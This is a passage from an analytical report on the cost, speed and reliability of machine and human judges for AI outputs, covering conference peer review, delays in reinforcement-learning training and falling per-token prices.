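Those safeguards made grading slow in GDPval, where nine comparisons of an hour each take longer than the average task. If each grade took 5 per cent of the task's time, nine would take about three hours, but all would come from the same person. A team might reasonably pay for independent graders if it needs a trustworthy score for a public ranking, but it could rely on its own engineers if it only wants to know whether an agent can take over its routine work.

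The engineer can also check a machine judge's criteria while the details are fresh. If the judge then proves reliable, the engineer needs to spend time only on the set-up, not on every verdict.

### Machine reviews at a scientific conference

Peer review is one of the largest regular uses of expert judgement on long work. Before a conference accepts a paper, several researchers read it, criticise it and recommend a decision. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and needed more than 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process.

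The conference organisers added one machine review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that using GPT-5 for the reviews cost less than $1 per paper. A researcher paid $100 an hour earns $1 in 36 seconds. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the use of the model. The system finished all the reviews in less than 24 hours, an average of more than 950 an hour.

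The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its main argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised it and revised it. This costs more than asking for a review in a single prompt, so the team tested whether the extra steps helped. They had a model plant flaws in 120 published papers, creating 783 altered versions, and a machine judge checked whether each review had found the flaw.

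| Type of planted flaw | Found with one prompt | Found with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Main argument | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All types | 43% | 64% |

In RAND's tests on short answers, elaborate methods usually did no better than a plain prompt. Long papers may be different because a single reading must cover many kinds of problem. But the test counted only the planted flaws that a review found and did not penalize false or trivial criticisms, so a system that listed every conceivable problem would have done well.

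The conference also asked authors, reviewers and senior committee members to rate individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. Across 5,834 responses, machine reviews scored better than human ones on six of nine criteria. Their largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the reader had not considered (0.61). They scored worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

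Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from a machine, so their attitudes to AI could have affected the ratings in either direction. Authors favoured the machine reviews more strongly than reviewers and committee members did. An author may value a detailed list of improvements, while a committee member mainly needs to know whether the paper is good enough. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the machine was poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Significance was also the weakest category in the test with planted flaws.

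The trial added machine reviews to human ones rather than replacing human judges. The machine reviews gave no scores or recommendations, every paper still had at least two human reviewers, and people made all the decisions. Of the reviewers and committee members who answered, only 13.8 per cent said the machine review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6 per cent said it had not. Biswas and colleagues found that 47 per cent thought the machine had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49 per cent thought it had missed points a human would probably have caught. These results support using machine reviews alongside human ones, but they don't show that a machine could decide which papers to accept.

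The cost of less than $1 appears to cover only model use. People also inspected early results before the full run, and a second model flagged possible problems in the finished reviews for people to check. Reading the reviews took time too, and many readers complained that they were too long. If four people each spend ten minutes on a machine review, at $60 an hour, reading it costs $40, at least 40 times as much as generating it. A stricter length limit would save more money than a cheaper model.

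## When a slow verdict matters

A verdict can be cheap and still take a long time. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, look for errors in a mathematical solution and then discuss what they found. This costs about 6 cents a solution, while a single verdict from Claude Opus 4.6 costs about 40 cents and is less accurate. But the copies have to take turns, which adds delay. Whether the delay matters depends on what has to wait for the verdict.

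### Where the time goes

The delay in getting a human verdict includes the time it takes to find a judge. *CLAMShell* (2015), which is about speeding up online crowd work, divides the delay of a single task into recruiting a worker, testing and training them, and the work itself. *Tuning Crowdsourced Human Computation* (2016) assumes that the wait for someone to accept a task depends on how attractive the task is, while the time they spend on it depends on how much thought it takes. If so, higher pay shortens the wait for a judge but not the time the judge spends on the task.

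The wait for a human verdict can be short when almost anyone can do the job. For *NIMBUS* (2016), researchers had a robot send pictures to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, and paid 25 cents a label. Answers took from 13 seconds to almost nine minutes, with a median of 37.5 seconds. It would be much harder to find a tax lawyer or a virologist that quickly.

Human judges usually need minutes to read the work. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers. In *EstLLM* (2026), students took a median of 2 hours and 24 minutes to compare 24 pairs of chatbot conversations, or six minutes a pair. Some people are much faster than others. When annotators rated pairs of 500-word stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the fastest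 had a median time of 108 seconds and the slowest 418.

Disagreement between graders adds another stage. If two graders read an answer at the same time and a third settles their disputes, the third can't start until both have finished, so a disputed answer takes about twice as long as an undisputed one.

A machine judge reads the rubric and the answer quickly because it can process many input tokens at once. Writing its reasoning and verdict often takes longer because it produces them one token at a time. It may also have to wait for a program to run, a search to return results, or the company hosting the model to have free capacity. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), the fastest judge took about 1.5 seconds per request and the slowest about 90.

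Some verdicts, such as one on the bison diet, also have to wait for events, however quickly someone can read the proposal.

### Why a training step waits

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts the model after each batch of scored attempts. Developers call one round of attempting, scoring and adjusting a step, and training often takes hundreds of steps.

Many training methods judge an answer relative to other answers to the same question. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, use this formula:

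*advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores*

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The program can't calculate the group's average score until the last answer in the group has a score. It usually also waits for every group in the batch before it updates the model, so one slow verdict can delay the whole update.

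Suppose a training step has 1,024 answers, a verdict takes 20 seconds, and the judge can handle 128 answers at once. Judging then takes eight rounds, or 160 seconds. The speed and capacity are illustrative, but Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did train a model on 1,024 answers per step in *RollPacker*.

If 100 people judged the same batch at 6.4 minutes an answer, roughly the pace of RAND's lay graders, they would need about 70 minutes, because 24 of them would have eleven answers to grade and the rest would have ten. Over 500 steps, the machine spends about 22 hours judging. The people would need more than 24 days, working in shifts around the clock, not counting time for recruitment and disputes.

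One slow verdict can delay the whole result while barely changing the average time per verdict. If a single verdict in the machine's last round takes 90 seconds instead of 20, judging takes 230 seconds instead of 160. The same problem is larger in crowd work, where *CLAMShell* reports that the slowest tasks in a batch can take up to a thousand times as long as the median.

### Judging's share of training time

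Several research teams have measured how much of a training step machine judging takes up. Ye and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, and *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same kind of task. Gao and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trained a small model to suggest ideas to a larger one, and *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) compares several ways of scoring open-ended answers.

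| Study | Answers to judge | Judge | Share of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 128 per step, about 11 criteria each | Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 70–80% |
| *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* | 512 per step, about 11.5 criteria each | Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 52% (60 of 115 seconds) |
| *Beyond Repeated Sampling* | 1,024 per problem | a language model | 21% (85 of 413 seconds) |
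| Gao and colleagues | 1,024 per step | a 7-billion-parameter model | 7% |
| *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* | – | a generative reward model | 6% (7 of 129 seconds) |

The two highest shares come from judges that checked each answer against a long rubric, one criterion at a time. That meant about 1,400 verdicts per step for Ye and colleagues and 5,888 in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*. Both teams used the same judge model, and Ye and colleagues also had it reason before each verdict.

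Judging's share of a step also depends on how long the rest of the step takes. Gao and colleagues let their model write up to 16,000 tokens per answer, and writing took 71 per cent of the step. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that, with the same limit, writing took 84 per cent of the time for a coding model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95 per cent. A judge that accounts for only 7 per cent of a step may therefore still be slow in absolute terms. When Gao and colleagues made the writing faster, judging took up a larger share of the step.

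A team can shorten the step by using a faster judge, but this may produce a worse model. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, a lighter judge cut judging time from 60 seconds a step to 18, and the trained model's score on a set of medical questions fell from 56.4 to 48.9. This drop is larger than the new method's gain over a simpler training method, which scored 52.0 with the slower judge, though the researchers call the loss slight.

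Ye and colleagues got better results when the model being trained judged its own answers. This shortened each training step by up to 30 per cent and avoided the extra chips that a separate judge needs. The model scored 0.500 on the hard HealthBench questions, compared with 0.446 for a model trained with a separate judge. GPT-4.1 graded both, so the higher score doesn't come from the model grading itself.

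A slower training step can be worthwhile if the model needs fewer steps. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the rubric as the model improves. Each step took about 324 seconds, compared with 180 for a fixed rubric, partly because the model also wrote twice as many answers. But after 250 steps and 22.5 hours, the model scored higher than one trained with the fixed rubric for 500 steps and 25 hours.

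### Judging while the model writes

A training system can send each answer to the judge as soon as the model finishes it, instead of waiting for the whole batch. The times for a step are then:

*one after the other = writing + judging + updating*

*side by side = the longer of writing and judging + updating*

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* calculates that a step with 40 seconds of writing, 60 of judging and 15 of updating would fall from 115 seconds to 75 if writing and judging fully overlapped. The paper doesn't measure this saving, which is a best case because the judge can't start on an answer before the model has written it.

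*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, for a 7-billion-parameter model, adding a scoring method increased the time per step from 156 seconds to 289 when scoring began only after the writing had finished. Running the two at the same time reduced this to 196 seconds, avoiding about 70 per cent of the added delay. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it avoided about half.

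If the update still waits for every verdict, the model learns only from answers that its latest version wrote. Some systems save more time by letting the model start new answers while it is still being trained on old ones. The model may then have changed by the time a verdict arrives, so it learns from answers that an older version wrote, which researchers call stale data.

*DORA* (2026) describes a common safeguard, which is to set a maximum lag, K:

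*current version − version that wrote the answer ≤ K*

If the maximum lag, K, is 2, the tenth version of a model can learn from answers written by the eighth but not by the seventh. Waiting for a slow judge uses up part of that lag. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates lag that builds up while a model writes an answer from lag that builds up while the finished answer waits. In its experiments, allowing a larger lag slowed early learning.

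Researchers disagree about how much harm stale data does. *Part II* (2025), which describes a training system called ROLL Flash, claims that training on stale data can be faster without making the model worse. Gao and colleagues argue that it often reduces accuracy, and *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that very stale data can make the later stages of training unstable. A lag of one or two updates is probably acceptable for many purposes.

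Human judging would cause a much longer lag. Without judging, a step in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* takes 55 seconds. At that pace, about 70 updates would pass while 100 people judged the batch of 1,024 answers from the earlier example. New batches would arrive faster than the judges could finish them, so the queue would keep growing. A team that wants human verdicts in training would need to collect them in advance, or use them to train a machine judge.

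### When a person is faster

In an ordinary case, a user might ask for two drafts of a short email and pick one in 15 seconds, while a reasoning judge might take a minute (both times are illustrative). Nobody has to recruit the user, who already knows what the email is for and would have read the drafts anyway.

People have also been faster than a machine judge. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared crowdworkers with language models at marking errors in short texts such as weather forecasts and football reports. The crowdworkers took 129 seconds per text on average, while DeepSeek-R1 70B, a reasoning model run on the researchers' own computers, took 228. Llama 3.3, the model this version of DeepSeek-R1 was built from, took 22 seconds, but its marks matched the human ones less closely than DeepSeek-R1's did.

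However, the crowdworkers were faster than only one of the judges, DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 9 seconds, and o3-mini, which like DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, took 22. Both ran on their providers' computers, so DeepSeek-R1 may have been slow as much because of its hardware as because of its reasoning.

The user's advantage also disappears as the number of choices grows. Comparing four pairs of drafts would take the user a minute, as long as the machine judge takes. A hundred pairs would take the user 25 minutes, while a hundred copies of the judge could still finish in one minute.

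### How long each use can wait

The limits below are rough estimates, since the acceptable delay varies from one product or organisation to another.

| Use | Delay it can tolerate | Verifiers fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering a live conversation | up to about a second | small models with little or no reasoning |
| Training | seconds to a few minutes per batch | many machine judges at once |
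| Deciding whether to release a model | days, sometimes weeks | machine judges and panels of experts |
| A yearly benchmark | weeks or months | experts, with time to settle disagreements |

Live filtering leaves the least time for reasoning. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a safety filter that reasoned before deciding took 0.66 seconds per example on one chip, and a filter that didn't took 0.07. Most users would accept an extra half-second before a reply begins. But if the filter has to check every sentence as the model writes it, the delay could interrupt the reply repeatedly.

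An early verdict can be worth more than an accurate one when the situation keeps changing. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) tests decisions about a stream of text, with a score that counts both speed and accuracy. Jev, the decision model from the earlier comparison of cheap judges, scored 13 points higher than Luna when Luna reasoned briefly, though Luna was 27.5 points more accurate without time pressure.

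Making a judge faster helps only if it stays accurate enough. Turning off Luna's reasoning saved about a second but lowered its accuracy by 46 points, and its combined score fell to 31 per cent. Doing the same with Terra, the larger model, saved 0.8 seconds, and Terra was still right 82 per cent of the time when speed didn't count. Its combined score rose to 55.5 per cent, three points below Jev's.

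A team deciding whether to release a model has time to use human experts if it has already recruited them. At an hour per comparison, GDPval's 1,980 comparisons for one model would take 100 experts about 20 hours each, or half a working week. The team could run the machine judges overnight and have the experts start with the answers that looked most worrying. The delay matters only if the team wants to compare a new version every day.

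For a yearly benchmark, it hardly matters whether judging takes an hour or a week. The organisers have time to get second opinions and to run machine judging at cheaper overnight rates. But if judging takes three months, developers may have replaced the models before the results come out.

### What more machines cannot shorten

A batch can't finish before its slowest verdict, however many machines work on it. It also can't finish before the machines have done all the work:

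*time for a batch ≥ the larger of (longest single verdict) and (total judging time ÷ number of verdicts at once)*

In the example with 1,024 answers, the total judging time is 20,480 seconds. Raising the number of simultaneous verdicts from 128 to 1,024 cuts the wait from 160 seconds to 20. Raising it to 10,000 doesn't shorten the wait further, because each verdict still takes 20 seconds.

Extra machines help most when a job consists of many short verdicts. *PAIR* (2026) estimates how long a language model would take to judge every step of an agent's work. Over 500 training steps, it would have to give about 770,000 verdicts, which would take one chip 107 hours. Each verdict takes only about half a second, so 107 chips could finish in roughly an hour. The paper proposes instead using small programs that read the agent's internal activity. These would need about two and a half minutes in total,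 though someone has to train them first.

A long chain of reasoning is different because each token depends on the ones before it. For example, a judge that writes 3,000 tokens at 50 a second takes a minute. A second copy can judge another answer during that minute but can't write the second half of the first copy's reasoning. Faster chips and splitting one model across several chips both help, but only up to a point.

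The discussion in *Reasoning Jury* has the same limit. The three copies can make their first judgements at the same time, but then a moderator picks a speaker, the speaker replies, and the moderator updates its notes before picking again. This took about 11 requests per solution, or roughly nine stages in a row, compared with two stages when the moderator only combined the three judgements. The discussion raised the accuracy score from 80.3 to 82.3, a gain smaller than the usual margin of error of about three points. That might justify the wait in a yearly benchmark, but probably not in every step of training.

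Real-world trials are the extreme case. Suppose a developer trained a model to write plans for keeping subscribers and judged each plan by how many remained after six months. With enough companies taking part, it could test 1,024 plans at once, but each training step would still take six months, so 500 steps would take 250 years. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, attributes the much faster progress of digital technology to how much sooner people can try something and learn from the result. The developer could train on a quicker signal, such as cancellations in the first week, but finding out whether that signal predicts the six-month result would take at least one full trial.

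## How fast the price of a verdict of fixed quality falls

In 2023 a verdict from GPT-4 on a medium-length answer cost about 11 cents. In late 2026 a verdict on the same answer costs about a tenth of a cent from a cheap OpenAI model and about a cent from the next model up. But a cheaper verdict may be a worse one, so a fair comparison has to hold quality constant. Several research teams have done this for language models in general. Their estimates of the yearly fall in price range from less than half to 900-fold, and all of them cover the price of answering questions, not of judging answers.

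### Tracking the cheapest model that reaches a score

The usual method is to fix a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, did this for six benchmarks:

1. Choose a threshold, such as GPT-4's score on a set of science questions.
2. Go through the models in order of release, and keep each one that reaches the threshold at a lower price than every model before it.
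3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. Its slope gives the yearly fall.

GPT-4 scored 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions at PhD level. These models successively became the cheapest way to match it:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
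| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Each price is a weighted average in which the price of tokens read counts three times as much as the price of tokens written. The fitted line falls 40-fold a year. The fall from the first price to the last works out to about 27-fold a year, and almost all of it happened before June 2024.

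Across all six benchmarks, the rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The prices date from November 2021 to February 2025, and the fastest rates come from short stretches of that period. For example, the price of matching GPT-4o on the science questions fell 63-fold in seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. The fitted line, based on four models, gives a yearly rate of nearly 900-fold.

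In a May talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier (2025) repeated the range of 9 to 900 and said it was unclear whether prices would keep falling so quickly. He was also lead author on Epoch AI's analysis, so the talk is not independent evidence.

### Pricing the whole task

A price per token can mislead when some models write far more tokens than others, as reasoning models do. Epoch AI therefore left those out. Gundlach and colleagues included them and priced a complete run of each benchmark, multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. They then fitted this equation:

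*log(price of a run) = a + b × (score, on a log-odds scale) + c × time*

The coefficient c measures how fast the price of a given score changes. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
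| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the fall in price as 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The software estimate is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in price. Prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

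A later analysis by Epoch AI shows that a task can get cheaper even as tokens get more expensive. To solve about 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. Epoch AI's rough estimate of the overall trend is again a 5-fold to 10-fold fall in cost per year.

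### A slower fall since 2025

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examines how prices changed for models at every price level. Following each model's own price from month to month shows a fall of only 7 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because companies rarely change the price of a model already on sale. This method misses the main source of improvement, new models that can do more for a similar price.

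Zhu's preferred measure is a hedonic index, which economists also use for computers. It estimates what buyers pay for quality and removes that part from the price change:

*log(price) = a + b × capability + month effect*

The month effects show how the price of a fixed level of capability changed over time. Zhu measured capability by combining 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one number per model, and used prices from 86 providers. By this measure, the price per token fell about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval 10 to 59 per cent), which is the same as dividing it by about 1.7 each year.

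Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026, although the interval for those months is wide enough to include a modest fall or rise.

The result also depends on which benchmarks define capability. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the main estimate from 40 to 29 per cent a year, with an interval that included zero. Keeping all the benchmarks but using a different correction for measurement error gives about 53 per cent a year.

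The August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence* concluded that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. The more cautious November revision finds that the data do not establish a fall, since every interval includes both a fall and a rise. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind an earlier, rival estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who found that the cost of completing a task had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu accepts that *The Price of Intelligence* cannot test that result.

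### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Period | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | November 2021 – February 2025 | tokens from the cheapest model reaching a score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 – November 2025 | a benchmark run at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 – July 2026 | tokens across the market, at a given capability | 1.7-fold |
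| Zhu | up to July 2026 | a completed task | no clear fall |

Much of the gap comes from the difference in the periods covered. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, a method close to Epoch AI's. That price fell 1.6-fold a year for models above the middle of the January 2025 range and 2.3-fold a year for models above its top quarter. Both rates are far below 9-fold, so the price of the cheapest adequate model probably fell more slowly in 2025 and 2026 than in the two years before.

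The measured fall in price also depends on which models are counted. The OECD built an index for the whole market, including models that handle images and sound, and Zhu reports that it fell about 80 per cent between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI found a median fall of 50-fold a year, using prices mostly from the same period. A buyer who switches to each new cheaper model saves far more than the market average suggests.

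*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models into price tiers and estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one. Those rates, 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year, are close to Zhu's. But they don't hold quality fixed, since an economy model from 2026 can do much more than one from 2023.

### Whether judging follows

Five of Epoch AI's six benchmarks have answer keys or tests. In the sixth, Chatbot Arena, people judge the models' replies in open-ended conversations. So none of the price series measures what it costs to get a good verdict from a model.

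Using a model as a judge costs the same per token as any other use, so the cost of judging should fall as well. A judge reads more than it writes, but this makes little difference to how fast the cost falls. When Zhu weighted prices at ten input tokens for each output token, a realistic mix for a judge, they fell 43 per cent a year.

It is harder to tell whether a model that answers questions better also judges better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) come closest to a common test in *Reliability without Validity*, where they gave 21 models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, the same sets of answers to judge. One set was MT-Bench, in which a judge compares two chatbot replies and is scored on how often it agrees with human experts. Two years of progress made little difference on this test. Leaving out pairs that the experts called a tie, GPT-4o, from May 2024, agreed with them on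 83.2 per cent of pairs, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, on 83.6 per cent.

On JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs each have an objectively correct choice, GPT-4o was right 66.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 81.2 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, 96.4 per cent. So newer models are much better at identifying the correct choice, but on matters of preference the older ones were already about as close to the experts as any judge in the study. Human disagreement may limit how close a judge can get.

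No published series seems to track judges' agreement with people per dollar over time, but Epoch AI's method can be applied to the MT-Bench results, using the prices that Norman and colleagues list for April 2026. GPT-4o, which cost $2.50 per million input tokens, sets the threshold.

- With Cohen's kappa as the measure, GPT-4o scores 0.451. The cheapest judge to match it is DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025 and priced at $0.56. The price falls about 2.6-fold a year.
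- With plain agreement as the measure, the cheapest match is GPT-oss 120B, released in August 2025 and priced at $0.15. The price falls about 9.5-fold a year.

The two rates differ so much because GPT-oss 120B has a kappa of 0.441, which is 0.01 below the threshold, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When most judges score nearly the same, a tiny change in the required quality can change the price severalfold. Both rates also leave out OpenAI's cuts to GPT-4o's price before 2026.

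At a lower threshold of 80 per cent agreement with the experts, the price in this group of models did not fall in the 21 months from July 2024 to April 2026. GPT-4o mini, which agreed with the experts 80.9 per cent of the time, cost $0.15 throughout, and no judge in the study was cheaper in April 2026.

A judge's quality on one task is also a poor predictor of its quality on another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and put 27 in its top tier for agreement with people. Mixtral 8x22B, from April 2024, was among them, with a kappa of 0.813, but it came second to last on MT-Bench and last on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' study.

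### Cheap judges on harder work

A lower price more often means a worse verdict when the answers are longer or more technical. In *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), models judged encyclopedia articles written by AI agents against real Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human labels 83.6 per cent of the time and cost 13.2 cents an article, while DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed 76.4 per cent of the time and cost 2.4 cents. The comparison covers only ten pairs of articles, with 390 labels in all.

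The kind of verdict also matters, because a buyer who needs only a pass or a fail can benefit from falling prices sooner than one who needs fine grades. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared cheap and expensive models as judges of 200 proofs. Most of the cheap models decided whether a proof passed about as well as the expensive ones, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. In ranking proofs by quality, Claude Opus had a correlation of 0.715 with human scores, while the cheap models had correlations of 0.62 to 0.68.

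### One verdict from 2023 to 2026

Take a standard verdict in which the judge reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300. This table prices it with OpenAI models, which researchers often use as judges:

| Date of price | Judge | Per million tokens read / written | Cost of one verdict | Agreement on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 / $60 | 10.8 cents | over 80%, in an earlier study |
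| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | $0.15 / $0.60 | 0.06 cents | 80.9% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | 1.05 cents | 83.2% |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | $2 / $8 | 0.84 cents | 83.0% |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | 0.10 cents | no result |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | 0.96 cents | no result |

GPT-4's list price comes from *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, an article about price competition between AI companies. The writing prices for the two GPT-4o models are calculated from Epoch AI's averages, and the one for GPT-4.1 is based on an assumed ratio of writing to reading, the same as GPT-4o's.

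No single test covers the whole period. Norman and colleagues included no judge from 2023, and their study came out before GPT-5.6. The figure for GPT-4 comes from the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), that study found more than 80 per cent agreement for strong judges. Combining results from separate studies is risky even when they use the same test. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 71.0 per cent of MT-Bench verdicts, while Norman and colleagues report 82.5 per cent for the same model. The instructions to the judge and the treatment of ties can shift the figure by that much.

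How fast the price falls depends mostly on which model counts as the standard judge. From GPT-4 to Luna, the price of a verdict fell about 110-fold in three and a half years, or a little under fourfold a year. From GPT-4 to Terra, it fell about 11-fold, or twofold a year. Luna is probably good enough for short answers, since Terra agreed with people only 2.1 points more often than Luna did in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison. But a Luna verdict costs more than a GPT-4o mini verdict did in 2024, so most of the price drop among the cheapest judges came in the first 16 months.

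The price of a verdict varies more between models on a single day than it changed from GPT-4 to Luna. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse data, found list prices on 6 October 2026 from $0.06 to $10 per million tokens read and from $0.40 to $50 per million written. At these prices, the standard verdict would cost from 0.03 cents to 4.5 cents, a 150-fold difference.

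Prices of existing models can also rise or fall sharply. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*, a post on an investor's blog, dates Luna's current price to 30 July 2026 and cites a report that it was an 80 per cent cut. Before the cut, a Luna verdict would have cost about half a cent. The cut came too late to affect Zhu's index, which ends in July. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that DeepSeek raised the price of its V4-Pro model in August, from $0.435 to as much as $1.32 per million tokens read and from $0.87 to as much as $3.96 per million written. At the peak rate, a standard verdict now costs about 0.5 cents, up from 0.16.

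All these figures are for a judge that writes only 300 tokens. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a panel of five top-end judges wrote about 23,000 tokens to decide one criterion, or 4,600 each. If Terra wrote that much, the standard verdict would cost about 6 cents, more than half of what it cost with GPT-4 in 2023. A panel of five small models cut the cost per criterion by 97 per cent, from 6.4 cents to 0.19 cents, but its decisions did not match the top-end panel's closely enough for it to replace that panel.

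Paying for more reasoning does not always improve the verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch raised the reasoning effort of their three language-model judges, but the median verdict still repeated the decision model Jev's wrong answer on all 84 confident errors they examined.

### What graders are paid

No comparable series seems to exist for the pay of human graders. The rates above come from different jobs in roughly the same period: about $16 an hour for crowd workers and $60 for office staff in the RAND study, about $47 for the professionals in GDPval at median wages, and $100 for machine learning experts in PaperBench. They show how much more expertise costs, but not whether pay for any one kind of grader has risen since 2023.

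Average pay would be a poor guide to how graders' wages change, for the same reason that average model prices are a poor guide to model prices. Suppose a company buys all its grading from crowd workers at $16 an hour and later buys half of its hours from experts at $100. Its average rate rises from $16 to $58, even though neither group's rate has changed. A constant-quality wage would track the pay of the same kind of grader doing the same task.

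Demand may have moved towards more expensive experts. HealthBench hired physicians, and PRBench hired lawyers and finance professionals. In Texas, people still scored the unusual answers after the scoring engine took over most of the routine ones. But MT-Bench already relied on expert judgements in 2023, and a few research projects can't show what the wider market pays.

For short answers, the break-even volume for a machine judge depends much more on the human wage than on further cuts in token prices. If a lay grader charges $6.38 for the standard verdict, as for an essay in the RAND study, GPT-4 was already 59 times cheaper in 2023, and Luna is about 6,600 times cheaper. Yet with a $10,000 set-up cost, the break-even volume falls only from 1,594 verdicts at GPT-4's price to 1,568 at Luna's, because GPT-4's price was already tiny compared with the grader's. Replacing the lay grader with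 an expert who takes as long but earns $100 an hour lowers the break-even volume to about 940 verdicts.

In training, the fall in token prices matters far more. A million standard verdicts would have cost $108,000 with GPT-4 in 2023 and cost about $960 with Luna now.

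## Why evaluation bills rise while prices fall

A standard verdict costs far less than it did in 2023, yet a thorough test of AI agents can now cost tens of thousands of dollars. Both can be true because the price of a token is only one part of the bill:

*bill = price per token × tokens per verdict × repeats × number of verdicts + cost of the rollouts*

Suppose a team judges 1,000 answers every year. Over a few years, token prices fall tenfold, but the team moves to a judge that uses five times as many tokens and averages eight verdicts per answer instead of using one.

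| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | a tenth |
| Tokens per verdict | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5 times |
| Verdicts per answer | 1 | 8 | 8 times |
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Judging bill | $20 | $80 | 4 times |

The team's bill rose fourfold despite the tenfold fall in price because the team is paying for a more careful judgement than before. The same case can therefore be cited as evidence that machine judging is getting cheaper or that it is getting more expensive. If the old method was good enough, the team could have kept it and paid $2.

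Rollouts can cost far more than judging. If each answer costs $2 to produce, the total rises only from $2,020 to $2,080. But if the team has the AI system attempt each task eight times, instead of judging one attempt eight times, the rollouts cost $16,000 and the total is eight times as high. People use "repeats" for both repeated attempts and repeated judging.

### What drives the judging part

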